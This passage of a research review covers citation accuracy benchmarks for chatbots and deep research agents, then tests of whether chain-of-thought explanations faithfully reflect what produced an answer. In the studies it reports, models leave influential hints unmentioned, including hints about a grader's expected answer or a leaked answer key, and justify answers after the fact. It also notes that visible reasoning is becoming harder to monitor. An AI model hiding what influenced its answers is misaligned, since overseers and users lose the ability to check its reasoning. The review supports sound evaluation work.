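1. A model extracts claims from the answer, each with its cited source, and the grader samples five per answer.
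2. A planning model searches for the source and related evidence, in up to five rounds, until it judges the evidence sufficient.
3. The system downloads the full text of selected pages, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

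A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. A reference failure means the source doesn't exist or the answer misdescribes it, and a content failure means the source doesn't support the claim. In one content failure, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's designers in fact required answers that would not change over time. A reader who followed the link would find the right paper and have to read some of it to notice the mistake.

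Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist. A single invented package or function makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The programming column below therefore shows the share of answers that are hallucinated, while the other three columns show the share of claims.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
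| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Claude with web search had the lowest average of the configurations tested, at 30.2%. Search helped most on research and medicine. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers, and Claude's programming answers got slightly worse with it.

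The results for research questions show which errors search fixed. We calculated the last column ourselves. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Dividing that by the share of claims with a real source gives the chance that a real source doesn't support the claim citing it.

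| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures among real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Search removed most of the invented or misdescribed sources from both models, but its effect on whether the sources supported the claims was very uneven. With search on, the real sources Claude cited failed to support its claims about a quarter of the time. For GPT-5.2 the rate was about half, so a reader who confirmed that a paper it cited existed would have learned almost nothing about whether the paper supported the claim.

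Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn papers' titles more easily than their contents because titles appear across the web, while the details appear mainly in the papers themselves. That would explain the results without search. To explain the results with search, they point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and much of the research literature is in PDFs. They also observed that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read, rather than from representing difficult papers more accurately.

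HalluHard's judge was validated on a small sample. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling a little over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, and they agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, the earlier search-based checker, and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. Its lead is only about seven claims over SAFE and about four over the OpenAI model, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. An error rate of around 12% could distort a comparison between two similar models, but it couldn't produce a drop from 83.9% to 29.5%.

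A larger problem with HalluHard is that its extraction step keeps only claims that come with a reference, so uncited claims don't affect the score. The benchmark therefore measures something close to citation precision and can't detect a model that leaves most of its claims uncited. The instruction to cite reduces this problem, but the hallucination rate doesn't show how well each model followed it.

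In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that models treat their own earlier citations as established. Programming answers improved from turn to turn, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce hallucinations. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, though it cited more sources as reasoning increased.

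In a separate test with 350 short questions, the models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had invented, but guessed more often about obscure ones that exist. A model may have seen enough mentions of an obscure paper to recognise its title without having learned what it says, and could then easily cite the real paper but invent its contents.

### Reports with hundreds of links

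Deep research agents make citations harder for readers to check, because nobody is likely to open a hundred links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested 14 models as deep research agents. Each model received web search tools and research questions from a pool of 130, and wrote reports with links in the text. A program then paired every link with the sentences it was meant to support, fetched the page, and scored each pair on three yes-or-no tests: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

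| Model | Link works | Same topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links was broken, but fewer than half of its citations passed the factual test. A reader who clicked a few links to check the report would nearly always find working pages on the right subject. Newer models weren't better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

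The last column measures groundedness in the cited page. A pair fails if the page contradicts the sentence or doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge model is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues call this factual accuracy, which is misleading because many of the failed sentences may be true.

Two choices in the method probably make the support scores too low. First, the program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but in the answer about the Orrin Bridge, the rule would pair an uncited sentence about the architect with the source cited after the next sentence. Second, the judge for topic received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the factual test, any fact beyond that point would count as missing. Neither choice easily explains the differences between the models' scores, since the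 same rules applied to all of them. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it but don't report how often they agreed with it.

The study's most surprising result concerns the amount of searching. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
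|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for nearly three quarters of it. Over the same range, the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% for both models. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, because a model that has gathered more pages is more likely to mix up which information came from which page.

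That may be right, but a model that searches more can also include more specific claims in its reports, and these are harder to support than general ones. GPT-4o's biographies similarly lost precision as they grew longer. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give a model a fixed list of claims to source and vary only the number of pages it had read.

The exact figures may also be imprecise, because some of the samples look small. The tables give percentages without counts, but at ten tool calls, for example, Claude's scores for working links and supported facts are consistent with 36 and 29 citations out of 39. The general decline is more credible than any single point on the curve because it appears in both models and over several steps.

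### Which part of the system made the mistake

A deep research agent usually consists of several agents. Searchers find pages and summarise them, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A citation can be lost whenever one agent passes its work to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to find where the loss occurred.

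The method compares each agent's output with the material that agent received and sorts the faults into four types. To illustrate these with the bridge example, suppose the orchestrator is writing from a researcher's notes.

| Type of error | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Writes that the bridge cost twice the estimate, when the notes mention no estimate |
| Reliance on uncited input | Writes that the bridge reopened in 1989, which the notes state without a source |
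| Uncited output | Takes the reopening date from a note that has a source, and drops the source |
| Insufficient citations | Cites source C for the closure and the cracks, and leaves out source D |

All four lower citation recall, but they affect the reader differently. Only the hallucination lacks evidence in the system's own material. When output is uncited, the evidence exists but the reader can't get to it.

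Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard for deep research, using 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Assuming one error per failed sentence, these figures and the share of errors that were hallucinations give a rough estimate of how many sentences were unsupported by anything the responsible agent had read.

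| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has less than half of AI-Q's citation recall, but it may well make up fewer claims. Its score is low partly because the final report cites the ID numbers of internal notes instead of the documents behind them. Readers can't trace those sentences to their sources, so the score fairly measures how much they can check, but it would be a poor guide to how often MS-Agent makes things up.

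TrajectoryKit has the opposite problem. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to sources that don't contain them. It was still competitive with MS-Agent on the leaderboard's measure of report quality, so that measure can't be capturing whether sources support the reports' claims. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller language model than the main agents in the other two systems. Hirsch and colleagues think this is the most likely reason it invented statistics, but they didn't test this by swapping the models.

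In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences and the researcher made them in 70.8%. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent with a fault. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore shows where a developer could catch errors but overstates how many of them begin there.

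Agents that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. MS-Agent's single-document summaries had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together. This difference fits the overload explanation for GPT-5.4's decline, since both suggest that models lose track of sources when they merge them.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with both, and report quality didn't change. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be chance. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat less likely to be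 chance.

To check the method, human annotators labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences. The method's verdicts exactly matched theirs on 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the annotators before they settled their differences. The method is accurate enough to show a developer which agent to examine, but it will often be wrong about individual sentences.

### Whether the source deserves belief

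None of these scores depends on who wrote the cited page. In the test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. The researchers counted those links as live after checking some of them by hand. Links to Reddit can also pass a test of support. If a Reddit user wrote that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931, a sentence that repeats the date and links to the post has perfect citation recall and precision.

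A post can be the best source for some questions, such as how other people fixed a particular fault in a washing machine, so a tester can't score credibility with a fixed list of good and bad websites. Credibility depends on the claim and often on the date, as the outdated leaflet from the tenants' charity showed.

A legal source can still support a claim after losing its authority, as when an answer quotes a court decision that a higher court has since overruled. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, from whom HalluHard took most of its legal questions, tested commercial research tools for lawyers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they search professional legal databases. Even when a good database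 guarantees that a cited case exists, the model may misinterpret the case, or the case may no longer apply.

News organisations have audited chatbots that cite their reporting. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

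The journalists could recognise distortions of their own reporting that an ordinary reader could not. They also judged context and whether the answers separated fact from opinion, so the 45% isn't comparable with a hallucination rate from HalluHard or a support score from Onweller and colleagues. But the two narrower figures can be compared with each other because they come from the same answers and assessors. Sourcing problems occurred more often than accuracy problems, so a benchmark that scored only whether the answers were true would have missed the more common fault.

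## Testing whether an explanation matches what produced the answer

A citation check can show that a page supports a sentence, but not that the model got the sentence from that page. In the tenancy example, the leaflet supported the rule about double payment, but the chatbot wrote the same sentence after the engineer deleted the leaflet.

The same doubt applies to the reasons a model gives. Many models write out a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. These steps are also generated text, so the model may have reached its answer another way, even if a reader can check each step.

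### Convincing explanations that aren't faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. The system highlights the words that supposedly drove its decision, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it make better decisions because they trust it more when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights never reflect how the system decided. A study showing that explanations help users therefore isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

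Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against grading explanations by whether they give the right reasons. If a model made a bad decision for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model calculated the sum, while another part worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. That method is correct, but the model's description leaves out the lookup.

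Sometimes a reader can tell from the text that something is missing. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step without comment. But nobody could have spotted the lookup table by reading, so most tests change something and run the model again.

### Adding a hint

The most common test plants a hint in the question:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
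2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check, usually with a judge model, whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledged hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Some of those switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time for such reasons, compared with about 10% to 30% when hints pointed reasoning models to another answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) subtracts the chance rate:

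Effect of the hint = P(answer is X, with hint) − P(answer is X, without hint)

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with hints and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. In a second run without hints, it switches to the answer the hint would have suggested on 30. The hints' effect is 20% − 3% = 17 percentage points, or about 170 answers. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of the 200 switches, the raw acknowledgement rate is 60/200 = 30%. Excluding the switches expected by chance raises the rate to 60/170 = 35%, provided that none of those chance switches came with an acknowledgement.

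A tester can also design the questions to make chance matches rare. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, because a model is unlikely to guess a specific wrong answer without a list of options. It also keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to written reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead justified whatever answer they had picked. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

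In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Across five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Young didn't correct for switches that would have happened by chance. The last column below shows how much this could matter if 3% of runs would have switched anyway.

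| What the hint claims | Switches | Acknowledged | With an assumed 3% chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 49% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

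The correction matters most for the weakest hint, a sixth one that moved the target answer to the first position. It produced only 186 switches in nearly 6,000 runs, so chance could explain almost all of them. Young ran the models at their least random setting, which may have made chance switches rarer than 3%. The order of the five hints stays the same either way. Models were more open about hints that involved breaking rules than about those that applied social pressure.

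Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the gap.

The judge's standard affects both the measured rates and the ranking of models. Young's main judge model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to judge models. This standard is easier to meet, because a model can mention a professor's opinion without saying that it settled the answer. The second procedure put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%).

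A low acknowledgement rate also matters less if hints rarely sway the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore multiplies the share of answers that follow a cue by the share of those answers that the reasoning doesn't account for. In Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B switched in 44.6% of hinted runs and left 31.7% of the switches unacknowledged, while Seed-1.6-Flash switched in 22.4% and left 60.3% unacknowledged. The same calculation shows that both models made unacknowledged switches in about 14% of hinted runs.

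Most of these tests use wrong hints, so they may not show how models treat good information. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds generally, tests with wrong hints overstate how often a model will disclose a source that helped it.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for a single choice from four options, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning whether or not it concerns a hint. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn that the hint influenced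 it.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning at all, whereas a hint test looks for something missing from the reasoning. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

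In one test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four made no difference to the answer.

In another, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer clearly depended on the written steps in this case.

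Lanham and colleagues summarised the results by plotting how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. The area above the curve is zero if the cut or mistake never changes the answer, and it grows as the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Questions | Area, cutting | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
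|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in the three sets where it had the least effect. Those questions were easier, and the model could already answer most of them without writing out its reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy.

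Lanham and colleagues also checked two less obvious ways that the reasoning might mislead. Its wording could carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice, so they had another model paraphrase it, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could also benefit simply from having more text to process before answering, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy.

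Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Developers hadn't trained these older models to reason at length, as they do now, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Lanham and colleagues' explanation could still apply, since a more capable model can answer more questions without working through them.

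Neither result settles whether the reasoning is faithful. An answer may depend on every written step and also on a hint that the steps never mention. A model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning may still explain accurately why the answer is right, so an unchanged answer after the reasoning is cut shows only that the model didn't need the explanation.

### Removing a source

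The editing test has a close equivalent for documents, which is to take away the source and see whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the effect of removing the material that an explanation marks as important, and sufficiency is the effect of keeping only that material. For a cited source, a tester can calculate them from the probability that the model gives the same answer:

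Comprehensiveness = P(answer, all sources) − P(answer, all except the cited source)

Sufficiency = P(answer, all sources) − P(answer, cited source alone)

If the model relied on the source, the first figure should be large and the second close to zero. Here are invented figures for two of the tenancy chatbot's claims:

| Claim | All sources | Without the leaflet | Leaflet alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
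|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day deadline | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Double payment | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both claims score equally well on sufficiency, because the chatbot produces both when the leaflet is its only source. But it still produces the rule about double payment when the leaflet is removed, so only comprehensiveness shows that it didn't need the leaflet for that claim.

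Removing a source can also miss a real influence. If two pages give the same deadline, the chatbot may take it from one but use the other when the tester deletes the first. Both pages would then have low comprehensiveness, even though the deadline came from one of them. The tester would have to remove both together to detect the influence, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sources.

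### Citations attached after the fact

Some systems write an answer first and then search for pages that match it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations are unfaithful by design, since a page found after the answer was written can't have produced it. A system that reads its sources first can also attach a citation to an answer it already had, but this is harder to detect.

One study tested Command R+, a model that its developer had trained to give grounded answers with citations. The researchers took a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four words, added it to the end of another document, and ran the question again. If the model now cited that document for the same statement, they inferred that it was matching words instead of showing where the answer came from. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if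 the document was otherwise random, and in 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it.

Wallat and colleagues also planted phrases in documents that the answer already cited for something else, and got 55%. But the model might cite such a document again with nothing planted in it. Khan and Bhuyan, who swapped the Joker citation with this method, added the missing control:

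Attributable rate = P(cites the document, phrase planted) − P(cites the document, nothing planted)

The control made a large difference in the researchers' own data. With a 7-billion-parameter model and documents that the answer already cited, raw rates ran from 79% to 90%. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen documents that the model was already citing somewhere, so the high raw rates were not cause for alarm. For retrieved documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was essentially zero. The attributable rate for these documents was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

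Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None attached its citations more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web-page set. In this comparison, every model received the same five passages and couldn't search for more, so the agents might behave differently in normal use. Still, the result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

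Citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages and the altered one does contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked how many cases it explains. The test still shows that a few copied words can change which passage a model cites, so the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

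### Asking the model what it relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) combines the removal test with a direct question about what the model used. The model is given a question and some extra information, such as a user's suggestion, and ends its answer with a line that names whatever it relied on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues then remove the information and run the model four more times.

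They call the information influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when the information was present, but in at most one of the four runs without it. The information wasn't influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs, or didn't give it when the information was present. They leave out cases where the model gave the answer in exactly two of the four runs. The information counts as attributed if the final line names it.

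A model can make two errors. An omission fails to name influential information, and a false attribution names information that made no difference. The overall score, balanced accuracy, counts both equally:

Balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always names the information scores 0.50 because it makes no omissions but every possible false attribution. A model that never names the information, or names it at random half the time, also scores 0.50.

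Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The questions came with suggestions worded like "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The table shows five of the eleven, along with a small open model before and after training.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
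| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5's omission rate is 45%, so its score is 1 − (0.45 + 0.23)/2 = 0.66, the best of the eleven. GPT-5 mini named more of the influential suggestions, but it named the non-influential ones almost as often, so its final line is weak evidence of which suggestions influenced its answer. Suggestions rarely influenced the frontier models, and Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases. When a suggestion did influence them, most of these models usually did not name it.

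A model can be open about one kind of influence on its answers but not another. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned an answer key from its hidden instructions in 92% of the 40 cases where the key influenced its answer, but it mentioned users' suggestions in only 8% of the cases where those influenced it.

The training method, CREDIT, changes only the last line of a model's own responses. The corrected line names the information if the removal test found it influential, and reads "none" otherwise. The model then trains on the corrected responses. On the main test set, this raised the balanced accuracy of four small open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

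Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that names the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule works because a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, so the rule can't do better than chance. Three of the trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the main set of this test, up from between 0.49 and 0.68. So the training taught them something about their own behaviour that a user couldn't see by comparing the answer with the suggestion.

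What the models learned depended partly on the kinds of information used in training. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions made it worse at reporting the influence of search results, lowering its score from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this, and the benefit partly carried over to new kinds, but it made almost no difference to reporting the influence of notes in the model's hidden instructions.

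Where a model acknowledges a suggestion also matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its acknowledgement score reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. Users who see only the final answer would not benefit from that training.

An accurate list of influences can't replace citations. Under this definition, the tenancy chatbot's link to the leaflet is a false attribution for the rule about double payment. But the tenant can still use the leaflet to check the rule. A chatbot could label which sources support a claim and which ones it relied on.

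### Objections to the tests

Interventions can create inputs unlike those the model normally receives, so a changed answer might show that the unusual input disrupted the model, not that the model had relied on the missing text. Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some questions, perhaps because the model had rarely encountered such text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, where they hide sentences of a prompt to find which ones influenced an answer. They train a small model to imitate the main one and can update it with the main model's real answers to the shortened prompts.

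The objection is serious for tests that use dots or half-deleted prompts, but weaker for the tests that matter most for grounding. Users often suggest answers and searches often miss a relevant page, so adding a suggestion or removing a whole document produces an ordinary input. Controls like Khan and Bhuyan's also help separate the effect of a planted phrase from the effect of making any edit to the text.

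Another objection is that a model may leave out a hint without concealing anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's internal computation is too complex to write out in full, so any readable account has to leave things out. They ran hint tests on three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning traces didn't mention an influential hint. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the models had been using reasoning that the hint test classified as unfaithful. They also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect to the answer without ever mentioning the hint.

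Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% in groups of 16. They see this as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But a group of 16 would reach about 89% even if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally sees a single response. For hints in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more responses made little difference.

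Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave things out. They set four conditions: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the explanation must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A hint that changed the answer is a critical cause, so leaving it out breaks the third condition even if the rest is accurate. This standard seems right for judging an explanation, but failing it doesn't justify accusing the model of deceit. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a hint test can establish that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the reasoning didn't mention it, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the model chose the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit. The missing information is a problem for anyone trying to check the answer, whatever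 the reason it was left out.

The most serious objection to these tests is that none can compare an explanation with the true cause of an answer, because nobody has an independent record of that cause. Lanham and colleagues say this about their own work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Examining a model's internal processing helps in some cases, such as the sum of 36 and 59, but hasn't settled the general question. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared whether models acknowledged an appeal to authority with how strongly the appeal affected their internal processing. The correlation was almost zero, but the comparison covered only about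 30 responses, too few to show that the two are unrelated.

Any explanation simplifies, so a determined tester will always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of question, rather than asking whether they are faithful without exception. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining influence through behaviour. Their test checks whether the answer would have been different without the information, not what happened inside the model. This is narrower, but it covers much of what a user wants to know about a source.

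The behavioural approach may also stay useful for longer than tests that rely on written reasoning, because removing a source works even if the model writes no reasoning at all. Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) also suggests this. The drawback of the behavioural approach is the number of runs it needs. With four extra runs per source, checking a research report with 100 sources would mean producing the report another 400 times.

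## Whether answers hold up when users ask again or object

The chatbot corrected its 60-day deadline after the tenant pasted in the new law, but it repeated its claim about written demands when the tenant questioned it. It was right not to withdraw that claim, because the claim was true and the tenant had offered no evidence against it, although the reply is frustrating.

A well-grounded system should change its answer when a user presents good evidence against it, but not when the user merely objects. It should also give the same answer when asked again a week later, unless the facts have changed. Testers can check this by repeating the question, objecting, supplying evidence, or asking what a claim is based on.

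### Two revision rates

The first two requirements each need their own rate:

Warranted revision rate = wrong answers corrected / wrong answers challenged with good evidence

Unwarranted revision rate = right answers abandoned / right answers challenged without evidence

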